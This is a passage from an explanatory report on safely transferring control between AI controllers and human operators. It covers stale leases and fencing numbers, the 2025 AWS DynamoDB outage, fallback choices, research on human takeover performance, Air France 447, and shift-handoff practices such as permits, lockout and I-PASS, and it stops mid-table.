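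| 14:00:50 | The agent confirms that its lease is valid, then freezes just before sending a command for 65% | 33 | 55% |
| 14:01:00 | The lease expires | 33 | 55% |
| 14:01:10 | The operator takes number 34 and lowers the speed because of the leak | 34 | 40% |
| 14:02:20 | The agent resumes and sends its command for 65% with number 33 | 34 | 40% |

The drive rejects the last command because its number, 33, is lower than 34. This check doesn't depend on the time or the reason for the delay, and it works even if the agent is unaware that it has lost control. The agent should, however, infer this from the rejection and stop. The operator also didn't need to wait for the lease to expire, because 34 would have overruled 33 at any time.

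If the operator had taken number 34 but not yet sent anything to the drive, the drive would still have accepted the agent's command. Taking control should therefore include registering the new number with the equipment. The drive must also retain the highest number after a restart. Older equipment that cannot check numbers needs a gateway that every command must pass through. The number shows only who has control, so the drive would still carry out a mistaken command from the operator.

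This technique is well established in computing. Hazelcast, which supplies software for coordinating servers, documents a lock that issues such numbers, and the open-source project etcd provides a small demonstration of the expired-lease problem and its solution.

### An outdated plan at Amazon

In October 2025, a delayed process at Amazon Web Services (AWS) acted on an outdated plan and disrupted much of the company's cloud service in northern Virginia. The process was conventional automation rather than AI. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes what happened to DynamoDB, a database that many other services rely on.

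Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address book. One component, the Planner, regularly produced a new plan listing the addresses to use. Three copies of another component, the Enactor, applied the plans independently, so that updates would continue if one copy failed. Before starting to apply a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in use.

Late on 19 October, one Enactor passed this check and then ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them everywhere and began deleting old plans. At that moment, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor then deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the service and left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair. Engineers found the source of the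 failure in 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the failure began.

Like the paused agent at the pumping station, the first Enactor had checked its authority before the delay and acted after it. Amazon had guarded against two Enactors changing the same address at once, but that did not stop them from making changes in the wrong order. If each update had carried its plan's number and the address system had rejected any update numbered lower than the current plan, the old plan would probably have had no effect. AWS switched off both components worldwide and promised to fix the flaw before restarting them, but did not specify the fix in its account.

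Leases caused a second problem that night. Another AWS system holds a lease on each physical server that runs customers' programs, and it needed DynamoDB to renew them. As the leases expired, programs already running continued normally, but AWS could not start new ones on those servers. When DynamoDB recovered, the system tried to renew so many leases at once that they timed out before it could finish, and the retries added to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited incoming work, restarted parts of the system, and had all the leases back by 5:28 a.m. An operator of many pumping stations could have the same problem after a network failure if every station requested a new lease in the same minute.

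### If nobody accepts control

Sometimes a controller has to give up control and no other controller takes over. The system can then hold its last command, continue under a simpler controller, or move to a safe state, where it can remain without causing harm. AWS's servers in effect held their last command when their leases expired, so the programs already on them kept running.

Stopping may seem the obvious safe state, but at the pumping station it could leave the town without water. Suppose the tank is 5 metres deep and 75 per cent full, with the surface area of 500 square metres used earlier. At its present speed, the pump delivers 0.30 cubic metres a second. The town uses 0.25 by day and 0.10 at night:

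| Choice | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the pump at its present speed | The tank overflows after about 3½ hours | The tank overflows after about 50 minutes |
| Stop the pump | The tank is empty after about 2 hours | The tank is empty after about 5 hours |

Holding allows more time than stopping by day but less at night, so a fallback that always stops the pump would be the wrong choice for part of every day. An overflow wastes water and may flood the site, whereas an empty tank leaves the fire service without water and can let contamination into pipes that have lost pressure.

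Continuing under the PI controller would usually be better than either, because it adjusts the pump as demand changes. Whether it is safe depends on why the AI system gave up control. If its server crashed, the level sensors are probably fine and the PI controller can use them. If it gave up control because the two sensors disagreed, the PI controller might be using the faulty one, so it would be more sensible to hold the pump at its present speed while somebody checks the tank. In either case, the speed cap that protects pipe A should be in the motor drive, where it applies to every controller. If the cap were only in the AI system's settings, it would stop applying when the AI system gave up control.

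Holding the last command does not work for a system that needs constant correction to stay stable. The plasma in the tokamak drifts out of position exponentially fast unless a controller keeps acting on it. In a recent series of 251 runs on that machine, 38 per cent ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, and loss of vertical control accounted for 77 per cent of the identified causes. Shutting down also takes skilful control, so a safe state is useful only if the remaining controller can bring the system to it. The neural network performed worst while the plasma current was ramping down.

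An aircraft in flight cannot stop either. If the Predator lost its radio link, it would fly a preset loop until the link returned. It could not land by itself, so if the link stayed down, it would eventually run out of fuel and crash somewhere along the route. The NTSB found no standard, safety-based method for choosing these routes and recommended sending the aircraft to a safe crash zone instead. On one flight, a pilot had left the loop's altitude at its take-off setting after the aircraft moved to an area that required a higher one. At Nogales, the aircraft began to fly its loop, but this fallback required a running engine, and the engine had stopped, so the aircraft could only glide down.

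An automatic fallback can also do harm by replacing equipment that is working. During the Amazon outage, network delays made working servers fail their health checks intermittently, and automatic failover took healthy capacity out of service. Engineers restored that capacity by turning the failover off. AWS plans to limit how much capacity failover can remove from any one load balancer, a system that distributes traffic among servers.

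For each reason a controller might withdraw, designers can compare how long each option stays safe with how long a person needs to understand the situation and take over. If an operator can reliably take over the pumping station within 20 minutes, holding the pump speed is acceptable even at night. If the nearest operator is an hour away, the tank will overflow first, so the station needs to switch to the PI controller or stop the pump well before anyone arrives.

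## How well do people take over from automation?

A fallback has to keep a plant safe until a person can take control and operate it well. A person who takes over from an automatic or AI system often has little warning and does not yet know what went wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation makes takeovers harder because it removes the everyday practice that would have prepared people for them.

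### The ironies of automation

Designers often automate because they consider operators unreliable, and then leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In Bainbridge's account, these tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over if it fails. When an operator has to take over, something is usually wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than normal. But an operator who has spent months watching a screen is likely to have less skill, and has to work harder to compensate.

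People also have difficulty monitoring automation. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails, and FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 did not. Operators who are made to keep a log can still copy down a reading without taking it in. When a computer works faster and weighs more variables than a person can, the operator cannot check every decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

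Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose pipe A at the pumping station develops a slow leak. The AI system gradually raises the pump speed from 55 to 68 per cent to keep the tank level steady, so the level display looks normal all week. When the speed reaches its cap of 70 per cent, the level begins to fall and the AI system calls the operator. The operator takes over a pump that is already at its speed limit and a leak that has been growing for days.

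Bainbridge drew on earlier studies and industry examples, and did not measure how often these problems occur. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that their successors would never acquire the same skill.

### Why takeovers go wrong

Several separate problems can spoil a takeover, and they need different remedies.

One problem is the loss of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. According to Bainbridge, operators who control a process by hand remember few raw readings, but they do remember the predictions and decisions they based on them, including what they plan to do next. Building this picture takes time, so some operators used to come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. A sudden takeover allows no such preparation. How much awareness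 people lose also depends on what they do while the automation is working. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that drivers who turned to other tasks while using automation had poorer awareness than people driving manually.

An operator can know the plant well and still be wrong about what the automation is doing, which is called mode confusion. Endsley, an engineer who studies situation awareness, lists it as a possible cause of an Airbus A320 crash near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees, which is only about 850 feet a minute at an approach speed of 145 knots. At the pumping station, an operator might type 60 to run the pump at 60 per cent of full speed while the screen is set to accept a tank level. The AI system would then let the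 tank fall to 60 per cent.

Operators' skills also fade. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, whereas a beginner tends to overshoot in both directions. Bainbridge warns that an expert who has only been monitoring may perform like a beginner, because judgements of how far and when to adjust a control deteriorate without use. If the process then responds oddly, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant has a fault or the last adjustment was poor. The fallback at Yokkaichi depends on this kind of skill. Operators also find it harder to recall how to diagnose unusual faults if they don't use that knowledge.

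The last problem is misplaced trust. People check reliable automation less, so they may miss a failure or follow a bad recommendation. They can also trust it too little. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual. Better displays may help with mode confusion, but they do not restore faded skills, and operators do not learn when to doubt the AI system by practicing valve adjustments.

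### What happened when researchers made automation fail

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris studied people doing a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that makes recommendations from stored knowledge, and then made the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people lost less awareness if they had kept more control over the task. Endsley and Kiris think the loss most likely came from a shift from working with information to passively receiving it. If so, a supervisor given the same screen as an active operator will not gain the same understanding.

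In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend an earlier meta-analysis in which several of them combined 18 such experiments. "DOA" is the degree of automation, which is higher for systems that choose and carry out actions than for those that only gather information. The "lumberjack effect", named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, is the prediction that more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails.

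The meta-analysis measured this with rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. The correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance averaged +0.51 across 16 experiments. The correlation with performance after a complete failure averaged −0.34 across nine experiments. This negative correlation looked far stronger, at −0.90, in experiments that compared automation that only provided information with automation that also selected actions, but only two of those experiments included a return to manual control. The method also ranked conditions by whether their differences were statistically significant, so it shows the direction of the effect but not how many extra seconds or errors a failure caused. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments and experts in only three.

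The results were different for professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear crews in a simulator of a full control room. The crews' measured awareness rose as automation increased, and the researchers did not observe the predicted drop in performance after a failure.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the automation in this test never failed. It guided operators through procedures for a pressure relief system, and the failure was a valve in that system that did not close. The awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, but not whether they knew the current values. Each condition had eight crews, which may have been too few to reveal a difference, and the operators' own ratings did point towards the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning have argued elsewhere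 that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so small laboratory tasks cannot predict work in a real control room. However, Balfe's *Impact of Automation* tested experts in a complex simulation with three levels of automation and confirmed some of the laboratory findings.

The nuclear result is good evidence about cases where equipment breaks but the automation keeps working, such as when a valve jams at the pumping station and the AI system helps the operator diagnose it. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when the AI system itself stops or gives bad advice. The meta-analysis covers that case, though mostly with students.

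### How quickly drivers respond

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies that reported 520 average takeover times. Almost all the studies used driving simulators, and many had about 20 participants. Drivers took over sooner in urgent situations, when they received a sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Holding a device or doing a visual task slowed them down, while age had no consistent effect.

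The overall average was 2.72 seconds, according to a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. Averages for individual conditions ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At the slow end, drivers had a 60-second countdown and felt no need to hurry. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review of 25 studies that shows the same pattern for the most common time budgets, meaning the time between the warning and the point at which the automation can no longer cope:

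| Time budget | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s |

Drivers took longer to take over when they had more time, so these figures reflect how quickly they were willing to act as well as how quickly they could. A designer who treats 1.14 seconds as the time people need will overlook how badly they may drive when rushed.

Averages also obscure how slow some drivers are. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in 12 would need more than 7 seconds and about one in 100 more than 10. Martens and Zhang point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that collisions occur among these outliers.

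Takeovers can be faster in real cars. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, less than half the figure from the largely simulator-based studies. Some simulator studies leave out the warning. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the automation failed silently in every automated trial, so drivers had to notice the problem themselves. But the researchers had told them that the system might fail and cause a collision, so they had more reason to be alert than a night operator whose AI system has worked for two years.

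### Why the first response says little about understanding

Liang and colleagues count a takeover as complete when the driver makes the first conscious input, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent. A driver who swerves into another car can therefore still have a short takeover time. Martens and Zhang stress that the meta-analysis of 129 studies measured how fast people took over, not how well.

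The gap between responding and understanding is probably wider in a control room. A driver who looks up can see the road, the other cars and often the hazard itself, but the pumping station's operator has to find out why the speed has a cap, whether the contractor has finished with valve B and which level sensor to believe. Railway emergencies often call for a decision within minutes, according to Mussi and colleagues, whereas driving studies measure responses in seconds. Takeovers on ships also seem to take longer than in cars. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments on highly automated inland vessels that suggest takeovers of more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios, and a survey that suggests minutes for merchant ships, including the walk to the controls.

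Designers of control rooms should therefore not use the takeover times measured in driving studies. Some patterns from those studies are more likely to carry over, such as the long tail of slow responses and the delay caused by other visual tasks. Control room operators also have an advantage over drivers, because many plants change slowly enough to give them time to think. If the station's pump holds its speed at night, for example, the operator has about 50 minutes before the tank overflows.

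### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot, with two co-pilots at the controls and the captain resting. The BEA, the French air accident investigator, reconstructed the flight from its recorders in its 2012 final report. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight control computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

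One co-pilot announced almost at once that he had the controls, a very fast takeover by the measure used in driving studies. But he pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. He had to work out what was happening from the instruments and from two colleagues who did not understand it either. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the takeover began, and all 228 people on board died.

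The airspeed readings had been wrong for only about a minute. The BEA concluded that the crew probably never understood that they had lost only their airspeed information. The procedure for this was to fly at a known pitch and engine power, but the co-pilots had not practised it at high altitude, and they had not been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at that height. Fading therefore can't fully explain their lack of skill, since they had never had the chance to acquire part of it.

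The design of the stall warning made matters worse. When the measured speed became very low, the computers treated the data as invalid and the warning stopped. If the pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning started again. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar aircraft and landed safely, so a sudden disconnection does not by itself explain the accident.

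### Remote operation with AI support

Companies hope that one person ashore will eventually supervise several ships. Christensen and colleagues cite a controlled study in which operators performed worse with three vessels than with one. Having 20 seconds to respond instead of 60 also materially affected the takeover, and a lack of decision support made both effects worse.

Their own system uses AI to control the vessel between the alert and the operator's takeover. When something unusual appears, such as a fire or a flag signalling divers in the water, a model that interprets images chooses a cautious manoeuvre from a set of options that avoid land, or holds the vessel in place. The operator can override it at any time with a joystick. On 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under ten seconds recognised most of what slower, stronger models recognised, and the whole sequence worked in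 a run on the water.

This is evidence that AI can give an operator more time. The study provides little evidence of how well operators use that time, because only five sessions covered the takeover display, and these were meant to improve the design. Control-room research is also short of suitable participants. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has developed experiments with novices and formerly licensed operators to try to balance realism with laboratory control. There is still little direct evidence of how working control-room crews take over from a current AI system.

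### Giving people a better chance

An earlier warning helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve when drivers have somewhat more time than they need, but get worse when the warning comes far too early, since drivers may take it for a false alarm. The review proposes adjusting the warning time to the situation, by adding a buffer to the predicted takeover time. At the pumping station, the AI system could alert the operator when the pump needs unusually high speed to hold the level, days before it reaches the cap. Bainbridge similarly suggested in 1983 that automatic systems should watch for unusual changes and fail in an obvious way.

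Operators can also run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. This uses little extra electricity if the plant is stable. If the AI system saves 10 per cent of the station's electricity, fifteen minutes of manual control in a 12-hour shift would give up about 0.2 per cent of the station's electricity. The operator would stay familiar with how the pump responds and would regularly see which settings the AI system had been using. But this only gives practice in normal operation, and takeovers usually happen when something has gone wrong.

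Operators can use simulators to practice handling failures. Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator could teach how a process behaves, but that fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, and written procedures cannot cover every case either, so training also has to teach general strategies for unfamiliar problems. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, drivers took over faster if they had already done so once in the same experiment, but this does not show how long the benefit lasts.

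No training is sufficient for some failures. Bainbridge argued that a process that can become dangerous within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She argued that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

A company that names manual operation as its fallback can test whether its staff can do it. At the station, it would switch off the AI system and any dashboard or alarm filter that depends on it, then measure how long the operator takes to bring the tank level and pipe pressure under control. The test should include night shifts and recent recruits who have never worked without the AI system. It should also last long enough to show whether the company has the staff to continue for several days, because running a dozen stations manually for an hour is much easier than running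 them all weekend.

A few successful drills don't show that staff can take over reliably. Even if 20 drills in a row succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Staff who know a drill is coming will probably also do better than they would without notice at three in the morning.

### When more automation is safer

People do not necessarily do better without automation. The crew at Texas City overfilled the tower while controlling it by hand. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), people who performed a simulated weapons task manually made larger tracking errors than people with either of two levels of automation. People responded faster to a monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation, so the study supports leaving people only part of the work.

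Bainbridge also described cases in which automation helped. In one set of studies, people managed a single control loop better by hand, but performed better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots planned further ahead during emergencies if an autopilot was flying, presumably because it left them free to think. Likewise, an operator with a burst pipe might do best to leave the pump in automatic control and focus on finding the leak.

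Whether more automation makes a plant safer depends on both how often people have to take over and how well they do it. Suppose that manual control of the station leads to two overflows a year. An AI system that needs ten takeovers a year, of which 5 per cent fail, would reduce that to one overflow every two years. A better AI system might need only one takeover a year, but the operators would get less practice and might fail 20 per cent of the time. There would still be only one overflow every five years. The better system would lose its advantage over the earlier one if the remaining takeovers were also the most dangerous ones and each failure did more than two and a half times as much harm.

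## Which checks confirm the state at a handoff?

Operators taking over a running plant need a correct picture of its state before they give their first command. Industries that cannot stop for a handoff use briefings, permits, locks and second checks to provide one, and each method catches a particular kind of error. Even a good briefing, for example, passes on the outgoing controller's mistaken beliefs along with their knowledge, so somebody still has to check the plant.

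### Logs, briefings and read-back

A structured log has a fixed heading for each kind of information, which makes omissions easy to see. At the pumping station, the headings might be tank level, speed limits and the reasons for them, safety devices out of service, open permits and planned actions. The night lead operator at Texas City wrote a single free-form line. With a heading such as "equipment now holding liquid", the operator would have had to list the pipes and heat exchangers or leave the entry blank.

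A conversation helps when the reader would misunderstand a correct entry. HSE recommends that shift handoffs take place face to face, in speech and in writing, with both people responsible for the result. The night operator can ask why the pump has a speed cap, and the day operator may then remember to mention the contractor. The night operator can also check the written copy later, when the day operator is asleep.

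Face-to-face meetings and logs are not enough if nobody has decided what they should cover. On 11 December 2005, a fuel tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot north of London, and the vapour exploded. *Pass It On! Revisiting Shift Handover After Buncefield*, by Wilkinson, who had worked on the official investigation, and Lardner, describes the depot's handoffs before the accident. The supervisors met in person for about ten minutes and kept logs, but the log had no proper section for the busiest of the three pipelines. Nobody required the supervisors to go through the tank gauges and control screens together. On the night of the accident, the control-room staff were wrong about which pipeline was filling which tank.

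On the Saturday before the explosion, one supervisor handed over to a colleague and later took over from the same person. This is common with 12-hour shifts, which mean fewer handoffs and more familiar partners. But Wilkinson and Lardner warn that someone who makes a mistake can take over again without anyone having challenged it. They also say some handoffs deserve extra care, including those after a long absence, during a plant upset or in the middle of maintenance. A takeover from the pumping station's AI system while valve B is under repair would deserve extra care both because of the repair and because the operator may not have run the pump for months.

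Read-back catches errors in transmission. The receiver repeats an instruction, and the sender confirms or corrects it. If the day operator says "seventy" and the night operator hears "seventeen", the day operator can catch the mistake when the night operator repeats the number. This works only if the sender listens, and research on air traffic errors has repeatedly found problems at this step. Read-back also cannot show that the original message is false. If the cap in the motor drive has reset to 100 per cent, both operators can agree that it is 70 and be wrong.

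### The relief briefing in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers relieve one another several times a day while aircraft keep moving through their airspace. The FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014) divides each handoff into four steps. First, the incoming controller reads the status displays, watches the traffic and listens to the radio. The outgoing controller then explains anything abnormal, describes the traffic and answers questions. Next, the incoming controller announces that they have taken responsibility, and the outgoing controller notes the time. Finally, the outgoing controller stays to check for omissions and see whether the incoming controller needs help.

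The incoming controller watches before listening, so they can compare the briefing with what they have seen themselves. The announcement prevents a period in which both controllers, or neither, believe they are in charge. The review at the end catches things the outgoing controller forgot. Plant operators can easily lose this last check, as they did at Texas City, where the night lead operator left an hour before the shift ended.

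The FAA's *Administration of Facilities* tells managers to write a checklist for each position, review it every year and record the briefings where feasible. An amendment in the FAA's *Explanation of Changes* directs controllers to keep the checklist on display throughout the briefing.

Even so, errors remain common soon after a controller takes over. *En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough, 2008) examines errors in which a controller's action or inaction let aircraft get closer together than the rules allow. It cites an analysis in which each of the first three ten-minute periods after a change of controller contained 15 to 18 per cent of all errors, so about half happened in the first half hour. Repeated attempts to improve the briefing had not changed the pattern, and the FAA had no documented evaluations of those attempts.

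These figures don't prove that changing controllers is dangerous, because the earlier analysis had no data on the length of sessions. Every controller works the first ten minutes of a session, but fewer are still there after an hour, so more errors would occur early even if the risk never changed. If all sessions lasted 60 minutes, a constant risk would put half of the errors in the first half hour. If they all lasted 90 minutes, it would put only a third there, and the observed half would suggest extra risk.

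Bailey and colleagues also explain why a complete briefing can fail. Investigators can confirm from a recording that the outgoing controller covered every item, but not that the incoming controller understood the plan. An experienced controller may rely on a feel for the airspace and miss that one aircraft needs to turn within ten minutes. Similarly, an operator who knows the pumping station well might slow the pump because the tank looks full enough, unaware that the AI system was filling it ahead of a rise in electricity prices.

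### Permits and joint inspection

A permit to work prevents operators from starting equipment that somebody has taken apart. HSE describes it as a means of communication between the people who run a site and the people who do the work. The permit for valve B would identify the valve, the job, the isolation that protects the contractor and the time by which the work should end. If the contractor stops early, both sides need to record how far the job has got. They should also be able to look up a piece of equipment and find every permit that affects it, which the night crew on Piper Alpha could not do.

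A signed permit shows only what the signers believed. In a joint inspection, the contractor and someone from operations go to valve B before closing the permit. They compare its label with the permit, look at the coupling, and watch the valve stem while the control room sends a command. This catches unfinished work and work on the wrong valve. It also gives a second person a chance to question the job, which is useful when a contractor returns alone to their unfinished work, as at El Dorado in November 2026.

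The station's operator is several kilometres away and would have to send a technician or watch by video. Video is weaker evidence if the contractor points the camera, because the contractor could show the wrong valve without realising it.

### Lockout with an attempted start

Lockout physically prevents a machine from starting while somebody is working on it. *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019), a rule from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, requires workers to shut the machine down, isolate it from its energy sources and then fit a lock to each isolating device. They must then release any stored energy and verify that the isolation has worked before they begin. Push buttons and selector switches do not count as isolating devices. A "stop" command from an AI system would not be adequate either, because another command could reverse it.

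A common way to verify the isolation is to try to start the machine. With everyone clear of valve B, the contractor presses "open", confirms that the motor stays still, and returns the control to its off position. This catches a lock on the wrong breaker or an unknown second power supply. OSHA requires verification but leaves the test to the employer's procedure, and the OSHA *LOTO Tutorial* stresses that employers can fit their procedures to their own machines. Because the motor could stay still for another reason, such as a disconnected control wire, also measuring the voltage at the motor guards against false reassurance. If pressure or another form of energy could build up again, the workers have to keep verifying until the job is finished or the danger has passed.

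The rule also requires the site's owner and the contractor to tell each other about their lockout procedures, and the owner must make sure that its own staff respect the contractor's restrictions. At a shift change, the outgoing and incoming workers must transfer the lockout protection in an orderly way. J. J. Keller's *Shift changes* (2025) describes a hasp that holds several locks, so that incoming workers can add theirs before outgoing workers remove their own. This overlap is safe because a lock can only prevent movement, whereas two controllers who both command a pump can do harm.

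Normally, only the worker who fitted a lock may remove it. If that worker has gone home, the employer must confirm that they are off the site, make all reasonable efforts to contact them, and make sure they know the lock has been removed before they resume work. Before anyone restores power, workers must check that the machine is intact and that nobody is in danger.

The OSHA rule exempts installations that electric utilities exclusively control for generating, transmitting or distributing power. It is meant to protect workers, so it covers only part of what a new controller needs to know. For example, a lock on valve B's breaker shows that the motor cannot move the valve, but not whether the valve is open or shut.

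### Independent verification

In independent verification, someone who did not set a component checks its state without relying on the first person's result. For example, after one technician shuts a drain valve at the station, a second goes there later with a list of the intended positions, finds the valve by its label and works out its position from the stem. This catches slips such as shutting the neighbouring valve or turning the handle the wrong way.

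OSHA's much weaker rule requires someone other than the people using a lockout procedure to inspect it at least once a year. The inspection can show whether staff generally follow the procedure, but not whether a particular valve is safe at a given time. Visiting every component a second time would take too long, so a second visit makes most sense for components that have no reliable remote indication and could cause serious harm if left in the wrong position.

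### What evidence supports these methods?

Much of this practice rests on lessons from accidents. An accident investigation can show that a missing check mattered, but it rarely shows how often the same check fails or how many accidents it prevents. Wilkinson and Lardner found very little original research on shift handoffs, and the main study was Lardner's own unpublished master's thesis from 1992. Guidance for aircraft maintenance, hospitals and space missions drew heavily on that work. The guides partly repeat the same source, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

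Wilkinson and Lardner nevertheless conclude that industry needs to apply existing guidance more than it needs new research. This is persuasive for Buncefield, where the depot lacked basic arrangements that regulators had recommended for years. But the air traffic figures are also a reason for more research, because the FAA already had a detailed procedure and could not tell whether its improvements had worked.

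The best measurements come from hospitals. I-PASS, a format for handing over patients, stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver. In the synthesis, the incoming doctor restates the main points, which is a form of read-back. In the main study, *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), Starmer, Spector and colleagues introduced I-PASS for trainee doctors on children's wards at nine hospitals, along with training, feedback from observers and a campaign to change the wards' culture. They compared errors before and after, across 10,740 admissions.

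| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Medical errors fell by 23 per cent and preventable harm by 30 per cent. Non-preventable harm did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that patients had simply become healthier. Spoken handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient. The study had no control hospitals, so other improvements during the same period could explain part of the fall. Three of the nine hospitals had no significant reduction in errors. The study also did not separate the effect of the format from that of the training.

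The findings probably apply to the communication part of an industrial handoff. Control-room staff also hand over under time pressure, with interruptions and unfinished tasks, and I-PASS prompts them for plans and contingencies that a log may omit. I-PASS is much less likely to reveal a false instrument reading. A doctor can examine the patient shortly after the handoff, but the operator of a remote pumping station may have only the same screen that misled the previous operator.

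Serious industrial accidents are too rare to count in this way, but researchers could count mistakes in the incoming operator's understanding of the plant's state. Suppose an inspector finds a significant mistake after 20 per cent of handoffs, and a new procedure reduces that rate by 23 per cent, as in the hospitals. A study would need roughly 1,100 handoffs before the change and 1,100 after it for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Three plants with two handoffs a day each could provide about 2,200 in a year.

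### Reconciling people's reports with system records

Software can compare the outgoing controller's written report with the plant's log. Bishop and colleagues tested this with 13 students, who each looked after five patients on a hospital floor in a ten-minute game. The game's log recorded movements and deliveries but not conversations. After the game, each student had five minutes to write a report for a successor.

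The researchers' pipeline first used fixed rules to turn the log into simple facts, such as "Lily is in room 1". A language model put the student's report into the same form. The software then matched the two sets and marked each fact as confirmed by both sources, found in only one, or in conflict. It removed facts that later events had made out of date, so "Lily needs medicine" was dropped once the log showed a delivery. Finally, a language model wrote a new report from the remaining facts.

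Bishop and colleagues estimated how much searching each report would save a successor, and how much effort its false statements would waste. The median saving was 549 units for the pipeline's reports and 159 for the students' own. False statements wasted 46 units of effort in the pipeline's reports, compared with 136 in the students'. When the same language model wrote a handoff in one step from the log and the student's report, it saved about as much searching as the pipeline. But its false statements wasted 180 units, because the model repeated the students' mistakes and made up details of its own. Reports based on the log alone wasted a median of zero units but left out what only the students knew.

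The pipeline's advantage was measured with GPT-4.1 mini, which was already old by 2026, and it disappeared with a better model. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the direct summary did slightly better than the pipeline on the researchers' combined score and had no more misinformation. The remaining argument for the pipeline is that engineers can inspect where each fact came from and which sources disagreed. The software stored this information, but the finished reports did not show it to readers.

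The game's log was always correct, but a plant's log can be wrong. At the pumping station, the control system might record valve B as open while the contractor's note mentions a loose coupling. Software that treated the log as correct would reject the contractor's note, which is the only correct account. Removing outdated facts has a similar risk, because "valve B is under repair" would disappear as soon as somebody closed the permit, even if the job was unfinished.

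The study did not include a test with real recipients. Such a test would give some recipients the pipeline's report and others a direct summary or the student's original, then measure how quickly and accurately they continued. For use in a plant, the test should also include some false readings, because a fluent report might make recipients less likely to look for them.

### An AI system hands the pump to an operator

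At 17:30, the AI system at the pumping station must hand over control because its server is due for an update at 18:00. The pump is running at 60 per cent of full speed, and the tank is 75 per cent full. The contractor has restored power to valve B's motor for a test, but the coupling is still loose and the permit is open.

The AI system keeps control of the pump and sends the operator a summary. The summary gives the tank level, the pump speed, the 70 per cent cap and a rise to 65 per cent that the AI system has queued for 22:00. It also lists valve B as open, which is wrong because the AI system relied on position switches that register the movement of the motor rather than the valve.

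How recent the operator's evidence needs to be depends on how fast the plant can change:

$$\text{maximum age}=\frac{\text{error the operator can tolerate}}{\text{fastest likely change}}$$

If the pump stopped by day, the town's water use would lower the tank level by 0.03 metres a minute. An operator who needs to know the level to within 0.1 metres should therefore use a reading no more than about three minutes old. A pressure reading can be out of date within seconds. The speed cap does not drift, so an old reading of it is acceptable unless the drive has restarted since.

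| What to confirm | Independent evidence | How fresh | What blocks acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank level | Both gauges, if they have separate connections to the tank, and the flow meters | 3 minutes | The gauges differ by more than 0.2 metres |
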